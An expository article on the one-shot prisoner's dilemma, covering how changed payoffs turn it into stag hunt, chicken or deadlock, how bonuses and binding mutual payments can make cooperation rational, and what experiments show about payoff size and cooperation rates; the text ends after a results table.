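# One-shot prisoner's dilemmas with changed payoffs, and when signalling makes cooperation rational

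## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and what changes when its payoffs change

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both do this than if neither does. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute then concerned with military strategy. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

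The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two bank robbers whom the police hold in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber cares far more about their own freedom than about the partner's. Staying silent is cooperating with the partner, and confessing is defecting.

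This section covers the one-shot game, in which the players meet once and have no later round in which to reward or punish each other. In a repeated game, a player can make future cooperation depend on how the other behaved before. In a one-shot game, the players' choices depend only on the payoffs and on what each expects the other to do.

### The standard game

Points can stand in for years of freedom, with more points being better. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

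| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four letters name a player's possible payoffs. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5). R, the reward, is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3). P, the punishment, is the payoff for mutual defection (1). S, the "sucker's payoff", is the payoff for cooperating against a defector (0).

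If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, a gain of 2 points. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, a gain of 1 point. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does, so Row should defect. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The same reasoning holds for Column. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs, not what Column wants or how clever Column is.

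Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium because it is the only outcome where neither player can gain by switching alone. If both cooperate, either can gain by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can gain by defecting too. Mutual defection is also the only outcome that is worse for both players than some other outcome.

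Two conditions define the standard game in much of the literature. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, take both from Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 work. The first is the order T > R > P > S. Defection is dominant because it gives a higher payoff than cooperation against both a cooperator (T > R) and a defector (P > S). Because R > P, both players do worse when they both defect than they would if they both cooperated.

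The second condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that mutual cooperation gives the pair its largest combined payoff (here 6 points, against 5 when one player exploits the other). The argument for defecting does not depend on this condition. If T were 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the condition would fail. One player exploiting the other would then yield 10 points between them, so a pair who tossed a coin to decide who exploits whom would average 5 points each, compared with 3 each from mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that in games of this kind players can also beat mutual cooperation by randomising privately, without a shared coin. With T at 10, two players who each independently cooperate with probability two-thirds expect about 3.67 points each.

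### Changing the order

A prisoner's dilemma can be non-standard in three ways. The payoffs may be ranked in a different order, they may keep the standard order but change in size, or they may differ between the two players.

A change of size alone does nothing to the theory. Let T be 3.1, R 3, P 0.1 and S 0. A defector now gains a tenth of a point, whatever the other does, and two defectors forgo 2.9 points each. Defection is still dominant, and a player who cares only about these numbers still defects. (People playing for money do react to the sizes: Gächter and colleagues found more cooperation where mutual cooperation paid more relative to mutual defection.)

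Changing the order of the payoffs can produce a different game. Three well-known relatives of the prisoner's dilemma each come from swapping two adjacent payoffs in the order while keeping the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Swapping T and R, so that mutual cooperation is worth 5 and exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, or stag hunt.

| Assurance | Column cooperates | Column defects |
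|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to cooperation, and defecting is still the best reply to defection. The game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can take a stag only together, though either can leave to catch a hare alone. A player has no motive to exploit the other. The only reason to defect is doubt that the other will cooperate, and a player should cooperate when that doubt is small enough.

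Swapping P and S instead makes mutual defection the worst outcome. The resulting game is called chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Swerving is cooperation and driving straight is defection. Each driver's best reply is the opposite of what the other does, so the equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. A driver should therefore do the opposite of what the other seems likely to do.

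Finally, swap R and P. Mutual defection now pays 3 and mutual cooperation pays 1.

| Deadlock | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, both players should defect, as in the standard game, but neither has reason to regret the outcome because each prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. For example, two enemies are in deadlock if both would rather keep fighting than accept the truce on offer. An outsider who mistakes their situation for a prisoner's dilemma will wrongly attribute the fighting to a lack of trust.

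### How sure a player must be

The assurance game leaves the player with a question of degree, and a short calculation answers it. Let q be the probability, in Row's estimation, that Column will cooperate. Cooperating then gives Row an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S, and defecting gives qT + (1 − q)P. Subtracting one from the other, cooperating is better when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what Row gains by having matched a cooperator, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is what Row loses by having trusted a defector, weighted in the same way. In an assurance game both R − T and P − S are positive, and solving for q gives the critical belief, the lowest probability of the other's cooperation at which cooperating pays:

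(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Row is indifferent at exactly this value and prefers to cooperate above it. For the assurance table above, the critical belief is 1/(1 + 2), or one-third, so it can be rational for Row to cooperate even if Row thinks Column will probably defect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared stag is worth 4, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The critical belief is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or three-quarters. Both are assurance games, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate in the first and hunt hare in the second.

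A player who knows nothing about the other can reasonably assume that cooperation and defection are equally likely. On that assumption, defecting is the better choice whenever T + P exceeds R + S, or equivalently, whenever the critical belief is above one-half. Game theorists then call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium. Under maximin, a more cautious rule, a player chooses the option whose worst result is less bad, so everybody would hunt hare in every stag hunt. That seems too cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that maximin suits contests in which the opponent wants the player to do badly, whereas a partner in a stag hunt may be happy to see the player do well.

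In the standard prisoner's dilemma, no value of q makes cooperating the better choice, even q = 1. R − T is negative, so the left side of the inequality is never above zero, and the right side is never below it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating yields 3q and defecting yields 4q + 1, so defection leads by between 1 and 2 points at every value of q. In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and finds that defection leads by exactly 1 point at every value of q. These results depend on q being the same whether Row cooperates or defects, an assumption that players who expect to reason alike may dispute.

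The difference matters once one player can send the other a message. Suppose Row tells Column, "I will cooperate", and Column believes it. In the assurance game, Column now gets 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it has a reason to cooperate. In the standard game, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and has learned only that it can exploit Row. In chicken, the message hurts Row if Column would otherwise have swerved for fear of a crash, because Column now drives on. A believed signal can bring about cooperation only if its receiver would gain by cooperating in return.

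Mutual cooperation also requires that both players' payoffs change. Suppose Row keeps the standard payoffs and Column has those of the assurance game, so that Column gets 5 from mutual cooperation and only 3 from exploiting Row. Column would return cooperation, but Row still does better by defecting whatever Column does. Column can work this out, and Column's best reply is to defect too. Both get 1 point, although mutual cooperation would have given Row 3 and Column 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma because Column, unlike a player in the standard game, has to know how the other player ranks the outcomes and that the other player is rational. If Column wrongly believed that Row also had assurance-game payoffs, Column would cooperate and get nothing. The argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so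 it holds even if the stakes are far larger for one of them.

### Points, money and what players want

The numbers in a payoff table can be material payoffs, such as money, years in prison or territory, or they can be utilities, which rank the outcomes by everything the player cares about, material or not. Gächter and colleagues say explicitly that their tables list material payoffs and that they make no claim about utility. The proof that defection is dominant requires utilities, so when the payoffs are money, it shows what a player who wants only money will do.

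What a kind player will do depends on the form and strength of the kindness. Suppose the standard payoffs are in dollars, and both players value each dollar for the other as much as half a dollar for themselves. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5, exploiting a cooperator 5, cooperating alone 2.5, and mutual defection 1.5. The order is now T > R > S > P, which makes the game chicken. If they value the other's dollars as highly as their own, the four values become 6, 5, 5 and 2, and cooperation is dominant. Now suppose instead that they are indifferent to the other's income but would feel bad about cheating somebody who had trusted them, as if they had lost 3 dollars. T falls from 5 to 2 while R stays at 3, which makes the game an assurance game with a critical belief of one-half.

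In each case the dollar payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but the players' utilities do not. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the economics textbook project CORE Econ, uses the term social preferences for tastes like these, which make a person's utility depend partly on what happens to other people. Players with such preferences still maximise their own utility. *Mutual support in games* gives the example of a married couple who each choose the other's favourite kind of music because their utilities are altruistic. So when somebody says that a decent person would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma out of kindness, the game theorist's answer is that the payoffs should already include the kindness, and that once they do, the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

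Experimenters have not always distinguished material payoffs from players' preferences. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, separates a "game protocol", meaning the available moves and their material consequences, from a game, which also includes the players' preferences. In his example, a simplified bargaining experiment, a proposer offers a responder either half of a sum of money or a tenth of it. The responder may refuse the tenth, which leaves both with nothing. Early researchers assumed that responders wanted only money, predicted that they would accept the tenth, and took refusals as evidence against game theory. Weibull argues that the refusals are evidence against a combination of assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge, and that the assumption about preferences was false. He also points to evidence that a responder's refusal can depend on what else the proposer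 could have offered, so people may care about more than how much money each player ends up with.

### Is the result a tautology?

An obvious objection to this defence is that if every cooperator turns out to have been playing some other game, then "rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma" can never be false. It is then hard to see what anyone learns from it.

The economist Ken Binmore accepts the description and regards it as a strength. In his view, which Lehtinen quotes at length, payoffs record choices. We ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If he would defect, we write a larger number for defecting in that case. We then fill in the other numbers by asking what he would do if he knew that she had defected. If Adam would defect in both cases, he contradicts himself by cooperating when he doesn't know which case he is in. If he does cooperate, we must have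 written down the wrong table.

Lehtinen agrees that players in a true prisoner's dilemma should defect and that all their motives belong in the payoffs before the analysis starts. He denies that choices can define those payoffs, because a player chooses only between two actions, and the outcome also depends on the other player. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy prefers that she accept, but none of his choices could show this preference, because accepting is up to Elizabeth. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) applies the point to the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff table represents each player as preferring that the other cooperate. Hausman takes preferences to be states of mind, specifically total comparative evaluations that combine with beliefs to explain what people choose.

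If that is right, the payoffs imply defection only with the further premise that players do not pick dominated options. This premise is very plausible, but it is a claim about people, and somebody could violate it. Lehtinen accepts that a player could cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma, though doing so would be irrational. His second argument against Binmore seems weaker than the one about Darcy. Lehtinen says that Binmore's questions about what Adam would do if he knew Eve's choice describe a situation Adam never faces. If such imaginary choices count, he argues, then so should an imaginary choice between both cooperating and both defecting, where Adam would pick cooperation. But if Eve has in fact cooperated, Adam's move determines whether he gets 5 or 3, even though he does not know she cooperated, while nothing he can do determines whether both cooperate or both defect.

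The reply makes it harder to infer motives from behaviour. *Prisoner's dilemma*, a page from the University of British Columbia, reports one round of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which 15 of 28 players (53.6 percent) cooperated. Some of the 15 may have misjudged the payoff table, on which defecting was better for them. Others may have cared about something besides points, and so have been playing chicken or an assurance game. The number of cooperators fits either explanation, and distinguishing between them would require separate evidence of what the players wanted.

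## Rewarding mutual cooperation

Kindness and guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game by changing what the players want. A reward for cooperating can also change the game, even when each player cares only about their own payoff. Its effect depends on its size and on whether a player who cooperates alone also receives it.

### A bonus from outside

Suppose a third party promises each player b extra points if both cooperate, and nothing otherwise. A government does something like this when it offers two firms a grant on condition that both share their research. In the standard table, mutual cooperation now gives each player 3 + b, and the other payoffs stay at 5, 1 and 0.

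A bonus of 1 raises mutual cooperation to 4, still less than the 5 points from exploiting a cooperator. Defection remains dominant, so a player who cares only about these points should ignore the bonus. People playing for money don't ignore it. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) found more cooperation as R rose, although T stayed above it. Defection stops being dominant only if the bonus exceeds T − R, the 2 points that a player gains by exploiting a cooperator without the bonus. If the bonus is exactly 2, Row does equally well either way when Column is certain to cooperate, but does worse by cooperating if Column might defect.

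Above 2 the game is an assurance game. This is the table for a bonus of 3.

| Bonus of 3 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The critical belief is the lowest probability Row can assign to Column cooperating and still rationally cooperate. It equals 1/(b − 1), where b is the bonus, so it is two-thirds for a bonus of 2.5, one-half for 3, one-third for 4 and one-tenth for 11.

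Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is. Row collects the bonus only if both players cooperate. If Column defects, Row still gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

The third party can close this gap by insuring the lone cooperator. If the bonus is 2.5 points and the third party also promises 1.5 points to anyone who cooperates and meets a defector, Row gets 5.5 rather than 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 by cooperating with a defector. Cooperation is therefore dominant. Both players then cooperate, so the third party never has to pay the insurance. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes a general scheme by Monderer and Tennenholtz, in which a third party turns an equilibrium into a pair of dominant choices by promising payments that depend on the outcome. The players must believe that the third party would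 pay the insurance if it were due.

### Choosing between two equilibria

Without the insurance, the bonus leaves two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players should expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria in 1988. The first is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Mutual cooperation payoff-dominates mutual defection in every assurance game.

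Risk dominance compares how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from each equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of Row's loss and Column's loss. In the bonus game, a player who deviates from mutual cooperation loses b − 2 points, and a player who deviates from mutual defection loses 1. Mutual defection is therefore risk-dominant when the bonus is between 2 and 3, and mutual cooperation is when the bonus exceeds 3. When both players have the same payoffs, this test agrees with the simpler test of whether the critical belief is above one-half.

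With a bonus of 2.5, then, payoff dominance and risk dominance favour different outcomes. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. As *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* recounts, they thought risk dominance mattered only where players are uncertain what the others will do, and a single outcome that is best for everybody seems to remove that uncertainty. They added an axiom that rational players choose such an outcome, and admitted that this was an unsatisfactory stopgap. But each player has a good reason to cooperate only if the other will, so the fact that both would like the result doesn't by itself give either of them a reason to cooperate. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and used risk dominance instead.

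Work on large populations also favours risk dominance. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 that if players adapt to what others have been doing and occasionally make mistakes, then as mistakes become rarer the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when everybody would prefer the other one. This happens because it takes more mistakes to leave the risk-dominant equilibrium than to reach it. With a bonus of 2.5, defecting becomes the better choice in a cooperating population once just over a third defect by mistake, but more than two-thirds of a defecting population must cooperate by mistake before cooperating becomes the better choice. The result depends on how people learn, and players who copy whoever is doing well may settle on mutual cooperation instead.

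Somebody who wants two strangers to cooperate should therefore offer a bonus above 3 rather than just above 2. A smaller bonus may be enough if the players have another reason to trust each other, or if they can talk first.

### Players who pay each other

There may be no third party with points to give away. In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed a compensation mechanism in which the players reward each other. Before the game, each makes a binding offer to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Both see the offers and then choose whether to cooperate. Each must pay if the other cooperates, regardless of their own choice.

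If each offers t points, the standard table becomes:

| Payments of t | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Row defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

When both cooperate, each pays t and receives t, so the payments cancel and both keep their 3 points. Against a cooperator, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperating is better once t exceeds 2. Against a defector, Row gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better once t exceeds 1. Any t above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. (Between 1 and 2 the game is chicken.)

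The outside bonus and the mutual payments both need to exceed 2, but only the payments remove the second equilibrium, because Column owes Row t for cooperating even if Column has defected, and t is more than the 1 point Row loses by cooperating alone. An outsider who pays each player a bonus of 2.5 spends 5 points, whereas two players who promise each other 2.5 spend nothing overall, since their payments cancel when both cooperate.

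Mutual payments don't make cooperation dominant in every prisoner's dilemma. In some, a lone cooperator loses more than an exploiter gains, so P − S is larger than T − R. A payment between these two amounts is large enough to stop a player from exploiting a cooperator but too small to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile, so the result is again an assurance game.

Self-interested players have a reason to make offers. If neither player offers anything, both expect to get 1. If Row alone offers 2.1, Column does better by cooperating whatever Row does, so Row can defect, pay the 2.1 and keep 2.9 instead of 1. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both to offer nothing. It is not an equilibrium for both to offer 2.5 either, because each could cut the offer to 2.1 and still secure the other's cooperation. In the standard table, the equilibrium is for each to offer exactly 2. Each player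 is then indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and exploiting one, so the equilibrium depends on both being willing to cooperate anyway. If players can offer only whole points, 3 each is also an equilibrium, because a player who fears that an indifferent partner would defect has no reason to cut the offer from 3 to 2.

The payment also has an upper limit. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) states the general principle that a payment must cover what the receiver would gain by deviating, and that the payer will offer no more than they would lose from that deviation. In the standard table the receiver's gain is T − R, or 2, and the payer's loss is R − S, or 3, so a bargain exists. The requirement that R − S exceed T − R is equivalent to 2R > T + S, a condition that the argument for defecting never used but that matters here. If T were 10, Row would have to offer Column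 7 points to prevent a loss of 3. If Column made a matching offer, Row would do better to offer nothing, let Column defect, and collect 7 for cooperating.

People who can enforce these payments may not be able to enforce cooperation directly. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* argues that arranging a transfer of rewards can be easier than writing a contract that dictates actions, because such a contract has to specify the actions. In construction and property sales, parties already put money into an account held by a neutral third party, who releases it on performance. Someone still has to be able to tell whether the other side performed.

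### Experiments with binding offers

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, ran the first experiment with this mechanism on a prisoner's dilemma. In their game, one player's T, R, P and S were 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the other's were 11, 7, 4 and 0. Cooperation becomes dominant for both if the first player offers 5 and the second offers 4. Cooperation rose from 26 percent without offers to 50.5 percent with them. Andreoni and Varian found this encouraging but also saw some evidence that tastes for cooperation and for equal shares affected people's choices.

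Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, set a harder test. They chose three games with unequal payoffs in which the offers that theory predicts produce an assurance game, so that players who have made good offers still have to trust each other. In the first game, mutual cooperation paid Row 40 cents and Column 52, mutual defection paid 28 and 24, and a lone defector got 52 (Row) or 60 (Column) while the lone cooperator got 8. If Row offers 12 and Column offers 16, the table becomes:

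| After the offers | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **Row defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Each player gains 4 cents by returning cooperation and loses 4 by cooperating with a defector, so the critical belief is one-half for both.

The experiment had nine sessions of 16 students each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Every student played 25 rounds, with a new random partner and role each time. For each game, two sessions allowed offers and one did not.

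| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| **Game 2** | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| **Game 3** | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Cooperation depended heavily on the size of the offers. It was lowest when at least one player would still have gained by exploiting a cooperator. It was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when the offers left a player exactly indifferent, and a further 18 to 38 points higher when both players would strictly gain by returning cooperation. The offers therefore had to give the other player a reason to cooperate in return, and showing goodwill by offering something was not enough.

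Charness and colleagues also found that players cooperated more when they stood to receive more, while the amount they stood to pay made no measurable difference. This fits the theory well, because whether Row has to pay depends on what Column does, so the payment cannot affect Row's comparison between cooperating and defecting.

They also found that equal offers worked especially well, which theory does less to explain. In the first game, among offers consistent with mutual cooperation in equilibrium, both players cooperated 77 percent of the time when the offers were equal, 52 percent when the offers brought the two players' payoffs from mutual cooperation closer together, and 40 percent when the offers drove those payoffs apart. In the second game, a player needed more than 8 cents to gain by returning cooperation. Both players offered exactly 9 cents in 27 cases, and both then cooperated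 in 23 of them. Perhaps equal offers make it easier for each player to believe that the other has understood the problem.

The games were not quite one-shot, because the experimenters re-matched students only within groups of four. Over 25 rounds, each student played each of the other three about eight times, although nobody knew who their partner was. The sessions without offers had the same arrangement, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. The experimenters had also picked students with high grades or a mathematical or scientific subject, who may have been unusually good at working out what to offer.

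Offers that leave the receiver indifferent also did poorly in *Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht 2010), an experiment with 240 participants. An investor could keep 2 units or hand them to an "allocator", which turned them into 8. The allocator could then split the 8 evenly or keep them all. An allocator who promises 2 units in advance leaves a selfish investor indifferent, and one who promises 3 gives the investor a reason to invest. The investment rate rose to about four-fifths by the last rounds when allocators could promise up to 3. It stayed around one-half when they could promise no more than 2, compared with about one-third when they could make no promises. However, allocators split the money less often when they could make promises. Roughly two-fifths split it when they could not, but only about a tenth did when they could promise 2 or 3. Bracht suggests that financial incentives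 may partly replace the willingness to be fair.

### Promises that undermine cooperation

Varian's mechanism only lets each player promise to pay the other a set amount for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie, in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), let players make payments depend on what both of them do. They showed that the players may then fail to reach an efficient outcome, even though contracts cost nothing to write and everybody knows all the payoffs.

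The standard table shows the problem. Suppose Column has offered to pay Row 2 points for cooperating. Instead of making the matching offer, Row promises to pay Column 3 points if both cooperate and 1.1 if only Column cooperates.

| After Row's promises | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Column does better by cooperating whatever Row does. Row can work this out, so Row defects and gets 3.9 points, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, while Column gets 1.1. Row never has to give Column the 3 points it promised, and the promise makes it clear that Row will defect.

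Column can do the same. Each player can secure almost 4 points this way, whatever the other has promised, but their combined payoff is never more than 6 points. So no pair of fixed promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable.

This is a serious objection to the idea that players who can contract freely will always escape the dilemma, but a weaker objection to rewards as such, because it depends on the rules for making promises. If players may promise only a simple payment for the other's cooperation, Row cannot make the promises in the table, and offers of 2 each do support mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie also assume that nobody can refuse a payment. Column would like to refuse Row's payments, because without Row's promises, and with Column's own offer still standing, Column would defect, Row would cooperate for the 2 points, and Column would end up with 3.

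Ellingsen and Paltseva examined a more general kind of contract. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), they proved that their contracting game always has efficient equilibria, and that the players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least their worst equilibrium payoff in the original game. Mutual cooperation in the standard table meets this condition, since it pays each player 3 and the only equilibrium pays each 1. However, the players aren't guaranteed to find an efficient equilibrium.

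*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler 2026) simplifies the negotiation to a single decision about whether to sign a contract that makes cooperation worthwhile. If the contract takes effect only when everyone has signed, signing is dominant. For example, with two players and the standard payoffs, signing raises Row's payoff from 1 to 3 if Column also signs, and commits Row to nothing if Column does not.

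### Not knowing which game it is

The players may be unsure whether mutual cooperation earns the bonus b. Suppose Row thinks the bonus is available with probability m and that the standard table applies otherwise, and Column knows no more than Row does. The average payoff from mutual cooperation is then 3 + mb, so cooperating can be better than defecting only if mb exceeds 2, or equivalently if m exceeds 2/b. With a bonus of 4, Row has to think the bonus more likely than not. With a bonus of 2.5, m has to be above four-fifths, and with a bonus of 2 or less, no m is high enough.

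These values assume Row is certain that Column will cooperate. If Row gives Column's cooperation a probability of q, m has to exceed (1 + 1/q)/b. With a bonus of 4 and a q of one half, m has to exceed three-quarters. Doubt about Column's cooperation compounds doubt about the bonus, so a player who has both doubts needs a large bonus for cooperation to be rational.

It can help Row if Column knows which table is real. Suppose Column cooperates when the bonus is available and defects when it is not. With a bonus of 4, Row averages 7m by cooperating and 5m + (1 − m) by defecting, so cooperating is better once m exceeds one-third, rather than one-half. The threshold is lower because Column defects when there is no bonus, so Row then loses only 1 point by cooperating, instead of the 2 points it would lose by failing to exploit a cooperator.

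All this concerns doubt about Row's own payoffs. If Row has the standard payoffs, doubt about what Column wants affects only q, so it gives Row no reason to cooperate.

Arend (2020), in *The expected prisoner's dilemma*, argues that rational players may cooperate when they don't know which of two games will set their payoffs. The games have the same players and the same choices, and a random draw selects one after the players choose. Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma, but averaging their payoffs produces one, which Arend calls an "expected" game.

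For example, T, R and S could stay at their standard values of 5, 3 and 0 while a fair coin decides whether the payoff for mutual defection is 4 or −2. The game is deadlock if the payoff is 4 and chicken if it is −2. The average payoff is 1, which gives the standard prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gets at least 0, but a defector may get −2, so a player who follows the cautious maximin rule will cooperate.

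Arend concedes that players who maximise their expected payoff will still defect. The argument for cooperation applies to players who follow maximin or maximax (choosing the option with the best possible result), or who are sufficiently averse to risk. Arend ran simulations with two identical players and a fair coin, altering the payoffs at random by up to 6 points and discarding every case where one of the two games was itself a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating was the maximin choice in about 42 percent of the remaining cases, the maximax choice in about 34 percent, and at least one of the two in about 69 percent.

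The last figure is not very informative, because it counts a case if cooperation suits either the most cautious player or the most reckless. Both rules also ignore probabilities, so a maximin player would cooperate in the example even if the chance of the −2 were one in a million.

Risk aversion is a better reason to cooperate, but it changes the game. Suppose the payoffs are in money and the players mind losing a unit three times as much as they enjoy gaining one. The possible loss of 2 then counts as −6, and mutual defection is worth −1 on average, which is less than the 0 a player gets by cooperating while the other defects. For these players the game is chicken, and each should cooperate if the other's chance of cooperating is below one-third. If the payoffs were utilities, they would already reflect the players' dislike of risk, the game with average payoffs would be a true prisoner's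 dilemma, and both should defect. Arend therefore shows that a game can be a prisoner's dilemma in average money without being one in utility, but does not show that cooperation is rational in a prisoner's dilemma.

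## How the size of the payoffs changes what people do

A selfish player should defect whenever defection is dominant, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. But when people play for money, many cooperate, and how many do so depends on the payoffs.

### One choice each

In most earlier experiments people played several games in a row, often learning the result of one before starting the next, so their choices may have reflected their experience as well as the payoffs. The 2016 experiment by Charness and colleagues avoided this by having each of 348 people in California make a single choice. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator got $1, and two defectors got $2 each. Only R, the payoff to each player when both cooperated, varied between sessions, from $3 to $6. After choosing, the players were unexpectedly asked to guess what percentage of people had cooperated. A guess within 5 percentage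 points earned $3. Another 199 people read the instructions and guessed without playing.

| R | Cooperated | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$3** | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| **$4** | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| **$5** | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| **$6** | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Each extra dollar raised the chance of cooperating by about 12 percentage points. The difference in cooperation between $3 and $6 is much too large to be due to chance, but the differences between $3 and $4 and between $5 and $6 are statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

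People also expected more cooperation when R was higher. Cooperators guessed higher than defectors (68 against 43 percent when R was $6), so some players may have assumed that others were like them. But that can't fully explain the increase, because guesses also rose with R among non-players, who had made no choice themselves.

The paper's title credits "social surplus", the pair's combined gain from cooperating, but raising R also reduces what a player expects to lose by cooperating. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q expects to lose q(7 − R) + (1 − q) dollars. When R is $3, the expected loss is about $2 for a player with the average guess of 32 percent. When R is $6, it is exactly $1 whatever q is. The gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, and the temptation to exploit a cooperator, T − R, add up to T − P, which was fixed at $5. Raising R alone therefore increases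 the gain and reduces the temptation by the same amount, so the experiment can't show which of them people were responding to.

Changing only P, the payoff for mutual defection, has a similar problem. Engel and Zhurakhovska did this across 11 games and found that cooperation fell as P rose. A higher P reduces the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, but it also increases what a player loses by cooperating with a defector.

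### Separating risk, temptation and efficiency

Gächter and colleagues set out to vary these incentives one at a time. They used three indices from earlier work by the economist Friederike Mengel:

| Index | Formula | Standard table (5, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | (P − S)/P | 1 |
| **Temptation** | (T − R)/T | 0.4 |
| **Efficiency** | (R − P)/R | 0.67 |

Risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Temptation is the share of T that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. Efficiency is the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that two defectors forgo. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves these indices unchanged, but adding a constant does not. Adding one point to every payoff in the standard table would halve the risk index, even though players would get that point whatever they chose.

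In the main experiments R was always 500. T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and the experimenters chose S so that risk was either 0.55 or 0.90. This orthogonal design gave eight games, one for each combination of high and low values of the three indices, so for any index there are pairs of games that differ only in that index.

In Study 1, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played all eight games without learning any results until the end. In Study 2, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played one game each. (A preliminary experiment with 62 people brings the total to 1,993.) Averaging the cooperation rates over the games gives the effect, in percentage points, of moving each index from low to high:

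| | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk, 0.55 to 0.90** | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| **Temptation, 0.17 to 0.38** | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| **Efficiency, 0.20 to 0.60** | +10 | +5 | +8 |

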